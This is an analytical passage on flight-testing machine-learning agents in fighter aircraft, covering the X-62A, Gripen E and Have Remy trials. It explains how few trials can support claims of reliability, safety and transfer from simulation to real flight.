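Valpiani told reporters that engineers could load a new version of an agent while the X-62A was waiting to take off, and that the crew could switch versions in the air. In December 2022 engineers sometimes replaced an ACE agent with an AACO agent in minutes, and pilots completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. An AACO official said that his team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. He credited the safety trips, which did not depend on how the agent worked, so the team could change the agent without having to prove the whole aircraft safe again.

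Changing the software between flights is an excellent way to improve it, but it makes the flights harder to use as evidence about any particular agent, because a good result may belong to a version that was replaced before the next flight. By September 2023 the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the successful flights did not all test the same software.

### What the record covers

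The official claims about these flights concern different sets of them.

| Claim | Flights it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 flight tests with agents in control | ACE and AACO together, 1–16 December 2022, against simulated opponents | AFRL |
| 21 test flights, with over 100,000 lines of software changed | ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | DefenseScoop |
| Passes within 2,000 feet | ACE's dogfights against a crewed F-16, September 2023 | Kohler |
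| No use of the safety switch by the pilots | ACE's dogfights only | Kohler |

Subtracting the 12 tests from the 21 flights does not give the number of ACE flights in 2023, because AFRL's figure includes tests for AACO and the officials did not explain how the two counts overlap. They also did not publish the number of individual dogfights, which could be much larger than the number of flights.

The claim about the safety switch covers only pilots' decisions to take over, and only some of the 21 flights. Kohler gives no figure for automatic disconnections. A pilot who knows that the automatic limits will protect him may let a doubtful manoeuvre continue for longer, so the agents could have worried pilots who did not take over. Valpiani said that the agents had done some things the team did not expect, but he gave no examples.

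According to The Debrief's *ACE Program*, Valpiani also said there were no violations of the training rules "in this test campaign". This result is more informative about the agents, because Falco had ignored those rules in the simulator. ACE's developers had since produced agents that could manoeuvre near a real fighter while obeying the rules, at least from the starting positions in the test plan.

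### Why officials did not say who won

DARPA broadcast Falco's victory live in 2020, but when it announced the real dogfights in April 2024, officials refused to give the score, citing "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron added that asking who won did not capture what the team had tested. He told reporters that the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents in a safety critical air combat environment". Gray similarly told Kohler that dogfighting was a problem that let the school start testing learned agents in the air, and that he thought the lessons would apply to any task.

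Hefron's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The team chose the starting positions, increased the danger in steps and kept changing the software, so a total score would have mixed easy fights with hard ones and early agents with later ones. A score could also help a foreign air force work out how good the agents were. But the team could still have described the agents' typical mistakes in general terms, and keeping the score secret would also hide disappointing results.

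The only hint about the results comes from Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary. In December 2023 he said that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say how DARPA had structured the test, or whether he meant flights, simulations or both. Kendall was also a strong supporter of the technology, and flew in the X-62A himself in May 2024 (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His remark is weak evidence that the agents won often, and it doesn't show how they would do in a test with a different structure.

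The flights support Hefron's claim that a team can put a learned agent in control of a fighter, let it manoeuvre close to a crewed aircraft, change the agent repeatedly and return everyone safely. Nobody had shown this in a full-sized fighter before December 2022, and it matters to every later programme that needs flight data.

The safety result is a much weaker claim than combat effectiveness, because the arrangements that made the tests safe would have worked for a bad agent too. An agent that flew timidly and lost every fight could have completed all 21 flights without a takeover or a broken rule. To show that an agent fights well, the team would have to publish how often it achieved its tactical aim, against which opponents and with what information. The safety result was also obtained in an aircraft with safety pilots aboard, which a Collaborative Combat Aircraft will not have. Valpiani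 acknowledged that no path to flight certification yet existed for aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### A live sensor in 2026

In ACE's 2024 demonstrations, the agents still did not have to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A flights for lacking real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. Chase Kohler, chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that humans had locked on to the targets in the 2024 dogfights while the AI flew the aircraft.

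In April 2026 a campaign called HAVE HEAT removed part of this help. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks an aircraft by its heat without sending out a radar signal. This time the AI agent itself locked on to the target, a live T-38 two-seat training jet, and used the pod's tracking data to fly the X-62A into position for an intercept. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

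This was an advance on the earlier flights and on the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the agents had perfect information. An agent that needed exact positions to fly would probably have failed. Lockheed's engineers integrated the agent and tested it on the ground in just three months.

Lockheed concluded that its AI could "effectively and reliably" get from sensor data to action. Nobody outside the company can check whether it was reliable, because Lockheed reported 27 intercepts without saying how many the agent attempted. Intercepting 27 out of 27 would be a good result, but 27 out of 50 would only be a useful start. Lockheed also made both the agent and the sensor, so it has an obvious interest in a favourable conclusion.

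An intercept is also easier than a fight, because it only has to bring the aircraft to a place from which it could attack. Lockheed did not say whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape, hide or shoot back. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes the aim as showing that live sensor data could inform the agent's behaviour. HAVE HEAT achieved that aim, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would perform against a capable enemy using flares or jamming.

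The school ran a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. Engineers installed an agent from a company other than the main contractors and tested stricter safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that they also added processors for handling sensor data. The Air Force did not name the agent's developer or report how often the agent approached a limit. The project's main value may be in letting the school compare more designs on the same aircraft, if outside developers can install an agent without rebuilding the aircraft's software.

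Kohler expected engineers to finish installing a new radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, by the end of 2026, and more elaborate tests to resume early in 2027. The plan is to build up in stages, as before, starting with the infrared sensor and moving on to several sensors and agents working together.

### Centaur in the Gripen E

In Sweden, Saab installed Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, in its newest fighter, the single-seat Gripen E, rather than in a special research aircraft. Saab (2025) reported three flights, the first on 28 May 2025 and the third on 3 June. The Swedish defence procurement agency, FMV, paid for the project.

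Centaur fought beyond visual range. Once the pilot switched it on, it flew the aircraft and signalled when he should fire simulated missiles. He could take back control at any time, according to Helsing (2025). On the third flight, ten months before HAVE HEAT, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and Centaur tracked its opponent using data from its own aircraft's sensors.

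TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reported that an airborne early-warning aircraft also sent both fighters targeting data and commands. In some scenarios the team cut off the command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it. This was a sensible test, since an enemy would try to do the same. Saab called it an assessment of robustness but did not publish the outcome.

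Saab counts all three as flights in Gripen E, but Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* says that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Saab is more likely to be right about its own aircraft, and Shephard may have meant that the first two flights had simulated opponents. Only the flight on 3 June clearly tested Centaur against another real aircraft.

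Long-range combat is in one respect safer to test than dogfighting, because the aircraft can stay many miles apart, but the winner is harder to determine. In a gun fight, an observer can at least see which aircraft is pointing at the other. At long range, the result depends on whether a missile would have hit, and these tests used a computer model to determine this. A mistake in the model could make a bad tactic look good, even with two real aircraft in the air.

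Saab and Helsing did not publish a score either, though they were less reserved than DARPA. Helsing claimed "human-level capabilities" for Centaur in controlling aircraft on complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. His opinion deserves some weight because he was in the cockpit, but he works for Saab, and one flight against one opponent could not establish how Centaur compares with pilots in general.

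The Swedish flights still show that a team could safely test a learned agent in an ordinary fighter, with one pilot aboard and less than six months of preparation. Saab credits the design of the Gripen E, which lets engineers change software quickly. It has not described its automatic safety limits in nearly as much detail as is available for the X-62A, so outsiders can't tell how much of the protection came from the aircraft and how much from the pilot.

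Saab planned more Centaur flights for the rest of 2025. In November 2026 it announced that it had also flown its own agent in a Gripen E, again beyond visual range, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. The Russian site NewsInfo.Ru, in *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, relayed a FlightGlobal report that the agent had also practised attacking air defences and that Saab had spent two years developing such agents. The Bulgarian outlet Таралеж, in *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция*, reported that Saab gave no detailed account of the number of flights, their dates or their results.

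Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, said the harder question was how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, which cited Breaking Defense. He thought introducing the agents could take from a few months to several years, depending on decisions by the Swedish armed forces and FMV.

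## How much a few trials can prove

An agent is reliable if it succeeds in a large enough share of its attempts. Testers can only estimate that share from the attempts they have watched, and the fewer they have watched, the further off the estimate may be. Readers can calculate how far off it may be if the testers publish the number of both successes and attempts. The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials published both, so this section starts with their 5-0 result.

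### What five wins rule out

Suppose Falco had a fixed probability *p* of beating Banger in any one fight, and no fight affected the next. Its probability of winning *n* fights in a row was then *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.9, Falco would win all five about 59 per cent of the time. With *p* at 0.3, it would do so about once in 400 tries, which is unlikely but possible. A tester therefore has to decide which values of *p* are too far-fetched to keep. The usual choice is to discard every value that would produce such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. The smallest remaining value is the one for which *p*ⁿ = α, where α is 0.05, so

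*lower bound* = α^(1/*n*).

For five wins out of five, the lower bound on the agent's true win rate is 0.05^(1/5), or 54.9 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the sweep is compatible with an agent that would beat Banger only slightly more often than it lost to him. The 95 per cent means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will set them too high at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular bound has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

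The calculation is one-sided because it sets only a lower bound on Falco's true win rate. A two-sided interval also sets an upper bound and allows 2.5 per cent for error at each end, which reduces the lower bound to 47.8 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that Falco and Banger were equals, in which case Falco would sweep the match once in 32 tries, or 3.1 per cent of the time. That is rare enough to exclude equality under the one-sided rule but not under the two-sided one. The one-sided rule suits someone who asked beforehand whether Falco was better. Someone who would have reported a sweep by Banger just as readily should use the two-sided rule, since equal opponents produce a sweep by one or the other once in 16 tries.

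A longer contest can give stronger evidence even if the winner loses some of the fights. Falco's 16-4 win over PHANG-MAN puts the one-sided lower bound on its chance of winning a fight at 59.9 per cent, higher than a 5-0 result would. If the two were equally good, Falco would win 16 or more of 20 fights only about once in 170 contests. The organisers knew that short contests are poor measures of skill. Their training software rated agents against each other, and DeMay and colleagues write that an accurate rating takes many games.

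### The cost of claiming reliability

A commander will usually want an agent that wins far more often than it loses. To claim a reliability of *R* with 95 per cent confidence, a team that sees no failures in *n* trials needs *R*ⁿ to be no larger than 0.05. For 90 per cent reliability, that takes 29 trials, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052, just above the limit. A single failure makes the test much longer.

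| Reliability claimed at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Lockheed reported that its agent made 27 intercepts during HAVE HEAT in April 2026. If the agent attempted no others, the lower bound would be 89.5 per cent, close to that in the second row.

These tests can also fail good systems. An agent with a true success rate of 99 per cent has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. An agent with a true rate of 95 per cent, which is better than the 90 per cent the test was meant to show, will get through all 29 without a failure less than a quarter of the time. A manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build something much better than the requirement or pay for more trials.

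A team can make the test easier to pass by allowing some failures, but this also lets more bad systems through. In an example from a guide by RAC, the Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, a device is required to work 90 per cent of the time, 80 per cent is unacceptable, and the device passes if at least 16 of 20 trials succeed. A device that works 90 per cent of the time has a 95.7 per cent chance of passing, and one that works 80 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance. With 20 flights, which would be a large test by the standards of combat AI, a team can barely distinguish between the two.

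### Flights on which nothing went wrong

Safety claims usually count the failures that did not happen. The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows:

*upper bound* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

After 21 flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.3 per cent, or between one flight in seven and one in eight. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of flights, gives 14 per cent.

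The figure of 21 flights comes from the ACE record, but the result is only an illustration, because Kohler's statement that the pilots never used the safety switch covers only the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported more broadly that they "never had to take over flying" and gave the figure of 21 flights in the next sentence, so a reader could easily assume that the claim covers all 21. If the dogfights took place on only five flights, for example, the upper bound would be 45 per cent.

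The team also has to decide whether to count failures per flight or per dogfight. When a flight contains several dogfights, the failure rate per dogfight will look much lower than the rate per flight. Either rate is legitimate if the team chooses it before seeing the results and doesn't later compare it with the other kind.

Even 21 flights without a failure would be far too few to justify routine use. To show that an agent fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. At the rate of the ACE campaign, which made 21 flights in ten months, this would take roughly 120 years.

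Testers therefore don't try to establish safety from the number of trials alone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts weaker evidence about the agent if a validated "runtime assurance manager" can step in when the agent exceeds its limits, as the safety trips do on the X-62A. This approach is sound because engineers can test a simple monitor much more thoroughly than a neural network. But it works only for safety. A monitor that stops the agent from hitting the ground can't get it behind its opponent, so evidence of combat skill still has to come from trials.

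### Five fights against one pilot

The bound of 54.9 per cent depends on counting Falco's five fights as five independent pieces of evidence. This is roughly acceptable for a claim about Banger alone, although he changed his tactics in the last fight. But DARPA was interested in pilots generally, and Banger was only one. If he was unusually vulnerable to head-on attacks, this affected all five fights.

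Statisticians call such results clustered, and correct for it with an effective number of trials:

*effective n* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *r* is the correlation between two fights with the same pilot. If every pilot had the same chance against Falco, *r* would be 0 and the five fights would count as five. If Falco always beat some pilots and always lost to others, *r* would be 1 and the whole match would count as one fight, since the other four could only repeat its result. If *r* were 0.5, the match would count as 5/3, or about 1.7, fights, and the formula for the lower bound would give about 17 per cent. This figure is rough, because the correction was designed for averages over larger samples and nobody has measured *r* for dogfights between pilots and agents. Still, it suggests that the match could establish little about other pilots.

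One fight against each of five pilots would have taken about the same simulator time and shown DARPA more about pilots in general, but less about whether a pilot can learn to beat Falco, because nobody would have had a second try. Five fights against each of five pilots would have given better evidence on both questions, and 25 two-minute fights take less than an hour.

Clustering affects flight tests too, because trials on the same flight share the weather, the crew and the condition of the sensors. HAVE HEAT's 27 intercepts were spread over eight flights, an average of about 3.4 each. When there are several clusters, the average cluster size replaces *n* in the formula's denominator. With *r* at 0.5, the 27 intercepts would therefore count as about 12, and even if none failed, the lower bound would drop from 89.5 per cent to about 78 per cent.

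In a simulator, if the agent and its opponent always react in the same way and start from the same position, every fight will be identical, so a thousand repetitions provide no more evidence than one. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that repeating a test under identical conditions shows some of a system's variability but does not show how it performs in other conditions.

### Software that changes between flights

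The formulas also assume that all the trials tested the same thing. ACE's trials did not, because its team kept changing the software between flights and, as Defense News reported, the pilots switched between agents in the air.

Suppose seven versions of an agent each flew three times without a failure. Pooling all 21 flights gives an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the failure rate. But if the last version differs so much that the earlier flights are irrelevant, its own three flights allow a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, because most changes leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. However, a small change to a neural network's training can alter its behaviour in ways that engineers can't read from the weights.

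One remedy is regression testing, in which the team runs the new version through the old tests to check that nothing has got worse. This is easy to do in simulation, and it gives the team some grounds for counting earlier flights as evidence about the new version. Another is a growth curve. The team plots a measure such as the rate of wrong decisions against time and fits a model of how quickly it is improving, so early failures help to predict later performance instead of permanently lowering the estimate. The Department of Defense recommends such curves for autonomous systems, but cautions that most of the models do not account for changes in the environment. This would be a serious problem for ACE, whose team made the tests harder while improving the software. The failure rate might have stayed level even if the agents had become much better, because their task had become much harder.

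The simplest remedy is to freeze the software for a while. A team can develop freely, then fly a block of trials with one unchanged version to measure its success rate. Developers dislike this because it delays improvements, but without a freeze there may never be a version whose success rate anyone can state.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI, requires test plans to track model versions and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. It calls for "robust statistical analysis" but leaves each test organisation to define what counts as adequate. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method that produced Falco, though the department intends to add it when test procedures have matured. Developmental testers can use the autonomy guidebook, which does not exclude reinforcement learning but is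 only advisory. The gap is therefore in the rules for operational testers, who are supposed to judge whether an agent is effective in combat.

### Spreading the trials over conditions

A team with few flights can still choose them well. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, opponents and other conditions. Nobody can test them all, and repeating the most convenient one would waste flights. The guidebook recommends designed experiments, which vary several conditions at once in a planned way.

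Suppose a team wants to know how an agent's performance depends on whether the fight starts high or low, whether the agent starts as attacker or defender, and whether it receives exact or degraded data about its opponent. The team flies each of the eight combinations once. Four flights start high and four start low. Within each group of four, the agent attacks twice and defends twice, and has exact data twice and degraded data twice, so the other conditions cancel out when the team compares the two groups. The team can use the same eight flights to compare attack with defence, and exact data with degraded data, again with four flights on each side.

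A team that changed one condition at a time would need 16 flights to make comparisons of the same size, with four in a standard condition and four for each of the three changes. The team could also miss a combination that matters. An agent might cope when attacking with degraded data or defending with exact data, but lose badly when defending with degraded data.

Four flights against four are still few if the team records only wins and losses. Suppose the agent wins all four flights with exact data and one of the four with degraded data. If the data made no difference, chance alone would put four of the five wins in the exact-data group about 7 per cent of the time. Measurements such as how many seconds the agent spent behind its opponent or how much damage it took would be more informative, because they would distinguish a narrow win from an easy one. Falco's 5-0 score leaves this out, since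 a fight it finished nearly destroyed would count the same as one it finished untouched.

The Pentagon's STAT Center of Excellence advises programmes on such questions. It dates from 2012 and supports about 20 major programmes, according to its *Scientific Test & Analysis Techniques*. Its *Best Practices and Test Planning Guides* include *Avoiding Categorical Data*, which is good advice for anyone who plans to report results only as wins. They also include a case study of flight-helmet tests in which the trials depended on each other and the team could not fully randomise their order.

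Designed experiments normally randomise the order of trials. If all the high-altitude flights came first, the opponent's growing experience could look like an effect of altitude. Flight testers have a good reason to resist randomising, because they build up to dangerous conditions in steps. A team can do both by using the build-up only to establish which conditions are safe, then flying the frozen agent in those conditions in random order, though this takes extra sorties.

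The guidebook also suggests saving expensive tests for conditions where the result is uncertain, since the team learns little from an easy win or a certain failure. This is an efficient way to find an agent's limits, but the success rate in the test is then no longer an estimate of the success rate in service. An agent that wins half of a set of deliberately difficult fights may be better than one that wins nine-tenths of an easy set. To get an overall rate, the team has to estimate performance in each kind of fight and weight it by how often that kind is likely to occur, which in a future war is largely a guess.

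### Adding what the testers already know

A lower bound calculated from five fights ignores everything else. The engineers may also have seen thousands of simulated fights, and a Bayesian analysis lets them include this knowledge. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible they find each value of *p* before the trials, and update it with the results. For wins and losses the arithmetic is easy if the prior takes the form of imaginary fights, *a* won and *b* lost. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the average estimate is

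(*a* + *w*) / (*a* + *b* + *w* + *l*).

A uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally plausible, has the same effect as adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the results. After Falco's five wins, the average value of *p* is 6/7, or 85.7 per cent. The 5th percentile is 60.7 per cent, so someone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95 per cent probability that *p* is above 60.7 per cent. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence bound this way.

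The answer depends heavily on the prior, because five fights are too few to outweigh it.

| Imaginary fights in the prior | Average estimate after 5-0 | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 won, 1 lost (uniform) | 85.7% | 60.7% |
| 5 won, 5 lost | 66.7% | 46.0% |
| 9 won, 1 lost | 93.3% | 80.7% |

A sceptic who starts with the prior in the second row and an enthusiast who starts with the one in the third can both reason correctly from the 5-0 result and still disagree about whether to buy the agent. A team should therefore state its prior before the trials and show whether other priors would change the decision, because if they would, the trials have not settled it.

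The last row could come from simulation. Suppose an agent won 900 of 1,000 simulated fights, and the team counted each as a hundredth of a real one. That gives a prior of nine imaginary wins and one loss. If the agent then lost five real fights in a row, the average estimate would drop from 90 to 60 per cent, and the team would be alarmed. If the team had counted every simulated fight in full, the same losses would only lower the estimate to 89.6 per cent, and the team would learn almost nothing from the real flights.

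No formula gives the right discount for simulated results. The discount depends on how well the simulator has predicted real flights, and a new programme can't know that yet. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian methods for autonomous systems and, separately, warns against relying too much on simulation. It advises testers to check whether live results match the simulator's predictions in their spread as well as their average. These checks are the best available basis for choosing a discount, but a new programme will have to make them with its first few flights.

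### Stopping when the answer is clear

Testers can also save flights by not fixing the number in advance. In a sequential test, they look at the results after every trial and then accept the system, reject it or continue. They have to set the stopping rules before they begin, because almost any agent will have a good run at some point and they could otherwise stop when they liked the score.

The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test. The team chooses a good reliability and an unacceptable one, say 95 and 80 per cent, and the risks it will tolerate of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, say 10 per cent each. After each trial, it divides the probability of the results so far at the good reliability by their probability at the unacceptable one. It accepts the system if this ratio reaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/9.

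A success multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so it takes about eight successes to offset one failure. The team can therefore keep score on paper, adding one point for each success and subtracting eight for each failure. It accepts the system at 13 points and rejects it at minus 13. Thirteen straight successes are enough to accept. With one failure, the team needs 21 successes, and two failures in the first five trials lead to rejection.

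If the agent's true reliability is 95 per cent, the test will take about 20 trials on average, and if it is 80 per cent, about 16. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 32 trials and allows up to three failures. But a programme using the shorter test has to reserve aircraft and airspace without knowing how many sorties it will use, and an agent whose reliability is between 80 and 95 per cent can keep the test going for a long time. In RAC's worked example, where the test is meant to distinguish a reliability of 90.5 per cent from one of 81.9 per cent, the earliest the team can accept the system is after 20 trials without a failure, even with error rates of 12.8 per cent.

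Thirteen successes in 13 trials show, at the error rate the team chose, that the agent's success rate is probably above 80 per cent, but they do not establish that it reaches 95 per cent. The ordinary 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate is only 79.4 per cent. The score is valid only for the version of the software tested, so after a substantial change the team should start again from zero or justify keeping some of the points.

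### What a few flights are good for

A small trial can still be informative when the effect is large. In 2019 a sceptic might reasonably have said that software would win at most one fight in ten against an expert pilot. If that had been true of Falco, its chance of winning all five fights against Banger would have been at most 1 in 100,000. Its five wins were enough to refute this view, but only for that simulator and that pilot. The first trials of a new technology often look for large effects, such as whether it can do the task at all.

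Test teams also fly to find faults, and a short campaign is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones. If a fault appears on a share *f* of flights, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent flights is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In 21 flights, a fault that appears on one flight in five has a 99 per cent chance of showing up, but one that appears on one flight in a hundred has only a 19 per cent chance. When a fault does appear, the recordings may show the engineers what caused it, and they can fix it without knowing how often it would have happened. Lockheed's team, for example, did not need a large sample to investigate why PHANG-MAN could win on one graphics processor and lose on another.

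Flights can also check a simulator that supplies most of the evidence. In the process set out in the Department of Defense's guidebook, the team first runs large batches of cheap simulated tests to find where the agent does well and badly. It then flies a few of the most informative cases. If the flight results differ from the simulator's predictions, the team looks for the flaw in the simulator, fixes it, and runs the large batch again. Each flight produces a continuous record of speeds, positions and commands to compare with the prediction, so even one flight can expose a bad model of the aircraft or its sensors.

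Probably the strongest argument for small trials is that a few flights can check a simulation, which can then be run a million times. Engineers test many things this way when frequent testing is too expensive. It works best for quantities the team can measure directly, such as how tightly the aircraft turns, and less well for the opponent's behaviour. If the simulated enemy pilot makes choices a real one would not, it will make them in all million runs, and a handful of flights against friendly test pilots may not reveal the mistake. More runs reduce the random error in the simulated win rate, but not the error caused by an unrealistic opponent.

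## Whether a result holds outside the tested scenario

A confidence bound describes further trials of the same kind. If a team flies its agent a thousand times against one opponent from one starting position, it will know the success rate in that scenario almost exactly but will have learned very little about a fight against two opponents.

Suppose the tested scenario makes up a share *w* of all the fights the agent will have in service, and the agent wins a share *p* of those. In the other fights, where nobody has tried it, it might win every time or never. Its overall win rate therefore lies between

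*wp* and *wp* + (1 − *w*).

If *p* is 95 per cent and *w* is one fifth, the limits are 19 and 99 per cent. More repetitions would measure *p* more exactly, but the limits would stay 80 percentage points apart, because the distance between them is 1 − *w* and doesn't depend on *p*. To narrow that range, the team has to fly the agent in other conditions or give good reasons to expect it to do about as well in them.

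Test pilots routinely use theory to extend a result beyond the conditions they tested. When an ordinary aircraft handles well at 20,000 feet, they can use aerodynamics to predict roughly how it will handle at 25,000. No comparable theory predicts what a neural network will do in a situation unlike those it trained on, so the test team has to consider each change to the scenario separately.

### From the simulator to the air

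Learned agents do almost all their practice in simulation, and no simulated aircraft responds exactly like the real one. For example, the real elevator may move a fraction of a second later than the simulated one. An agent that learned its timing in simulation may then pull too hard, correct too late and start to oscillate. *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas), which studies a learned controller for an eight-rotor drone, warns that even minor differences of this kind can make a controller much less effective.

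Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the F-16's airframe is unstable and a flight-control computer keeps it flyable, so a pilot's stick movement is a request to the computer. An agent that also flies through this computer does not have to learn to balance the aircraft, but it still has to judge how far and how fast the jet will turn.

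A common remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated flight, the software randomly changes properties of the aircraft, such as its weight or drag, so the agent has to find a policy that works for a range of aircraft. If the real aircraft falls inside that range, the policy will probably work there too. But designers can only vary the properties they think of. If they forget the delay in the elevator, varying the weight won't prepare the agent for it.

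Randomisation also reduces performance, because an agent that must be able to fly every aircraft in the range can't push any one of them to its limit. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small drone that used a camera to intercept a target in real flight. Its developers had varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent in training. They thought this had made the agent worse and did not know whether it needed so much variation. They only wanted to show that interception could be done, and they stopped developing other policies once one had flown successfully. Their result therefore doesn't show how much more the real aircraft could have differed from the simulated one before the agent failed.

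A wind tunnel offers a cheaper way to look for that point, because the team controls the airflow. *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle* (Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, 2022) used one to compare three ways of training a pitch controller for a small aircraft. However, Search, a military test pilot, thinks conclusions drawn from drone simulations would probably be invalid for high-performance aircraft because of differences in speed and manoeuvrability.

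### Have Remy

The Test Pilot School studied the transfer of agents from simulation to a real fighter in Have Remy, a project that ran through 2025. Graduating students worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-development division, to train agents that would steer the X-62A away from an incoming missile. The students defined the scenario and helped shape the training, which took hours and ran through billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

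Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot who took part, told Aerospace America that Lockheed developed dozens of agents. The agents started in simplified, randomised simulations, and the best went on to more detailed ones. In the last stage before the flights, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres the students expected to see in the air.

At least five agents then flew on the X-62A, in half a dozen flights over Edwards in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off by hand, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent flew the real jet in response to data about a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took over and set up the next run or landed.

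Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight. An even split among five agents would give each about 20, and the agents also faced different scenarios.

The agents mostly flew as a pilot might have, for instance by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. But First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight-test engineer aboard, described one agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left the crew floating in their straps. Wu said pilots would not recognise some of the manoeuvres as traditional ways to evade a missile. An odd manoeuvre could be a good idea that pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or it could exploit a flaw in the simulated missile. In either case, the flight would count as a successful transfer if the agent had flown the same manoeuvre in the simulator.

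Participants stressed that they were testing the transfer from simulation to flight, not the agents' ability to survive, since some scenarios offered no chance of escape. They agreed that the transfer had worked, and Lockheed called it "robust". But neither Lockheed nor the school published a figure for how closely the flights matched the simulations. Lockheed mentions that the students gave feedback on new algorithms for comparing the two, but it reports no results from them.

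To compare the simulator with the real aircraft, engineers could put the simulator into the exact state in which a run began, let the same agent fly it, and measure how far the real and simulated aircraft drift apart. A gap of 100 feet after ten seconds might make no difference, or it might decide whether the missile hits, so the engineers also need to compare how close the missile came in each case. Lockheed's engineers could reproduce in simulation what an agent had done in flight and then test a correction within hours, which is very useful for finding faults. But the timing of the comparison matters, because adjusting a simulator to match a past flight doesn't show that it can predict a new one.

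The Aviationist found it unclear whether the team repeated the cycle of flying and retraining or went through it only once. If the team repeated it, the later test points would come from different software than the earlier ones.

The largest limit on the result is that the only missile was a computer model. OJ Sanchez, who headed Skunk Works at the time, said the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive", according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), but the flights can't show that the response would keep a pilot alive against a real missile. Real crews also use flares, chaff and jamming, as The Aviationist points out, and Lockheed did not report any of these in the test. Have Remy is good evidence that agents trained in randomised simulations can fly violent manoeuvres in a real jet, but it provides very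 little evidence about whether they would survive a real missile.

A published evasion rate depends partly on how far away the missiles were when they were detected. In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025), a learned agent in a simulated F-16 escaped 80.89 per cent of missiles detected between 5,000 and 15,000 metres away, and 85.06 per cent of those detected beyond 8,000 metres. If the detection distances were evenly spread, the rate below 8,000 metres would be about 71 per cent. The agent's evasion rate would then be about ten points lower than the overall figure in a war where pilots detected missiles only within 8,000 metres.

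Lockheed Martin (2024) had already reported a successful transfer, in flights where an agent flew an L-29 jet trainer against a virtual opponent, with eight test cases per flight. That agent gave only heading, speed and altitude commands. This probably made the transfer easier, since whatever carried out the commands could compensate for many differences between the real and the simulated jet.

### From exact positions to sensor data

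In its dogfights, the X-62A's agent received its opponent's position, speed and attitude ready-made. Search estimates that this information amounted to fewer than 100 numbers, while a fighter's own sensors may produce megabits of data every second, which other software must convert into a form an agent can use.

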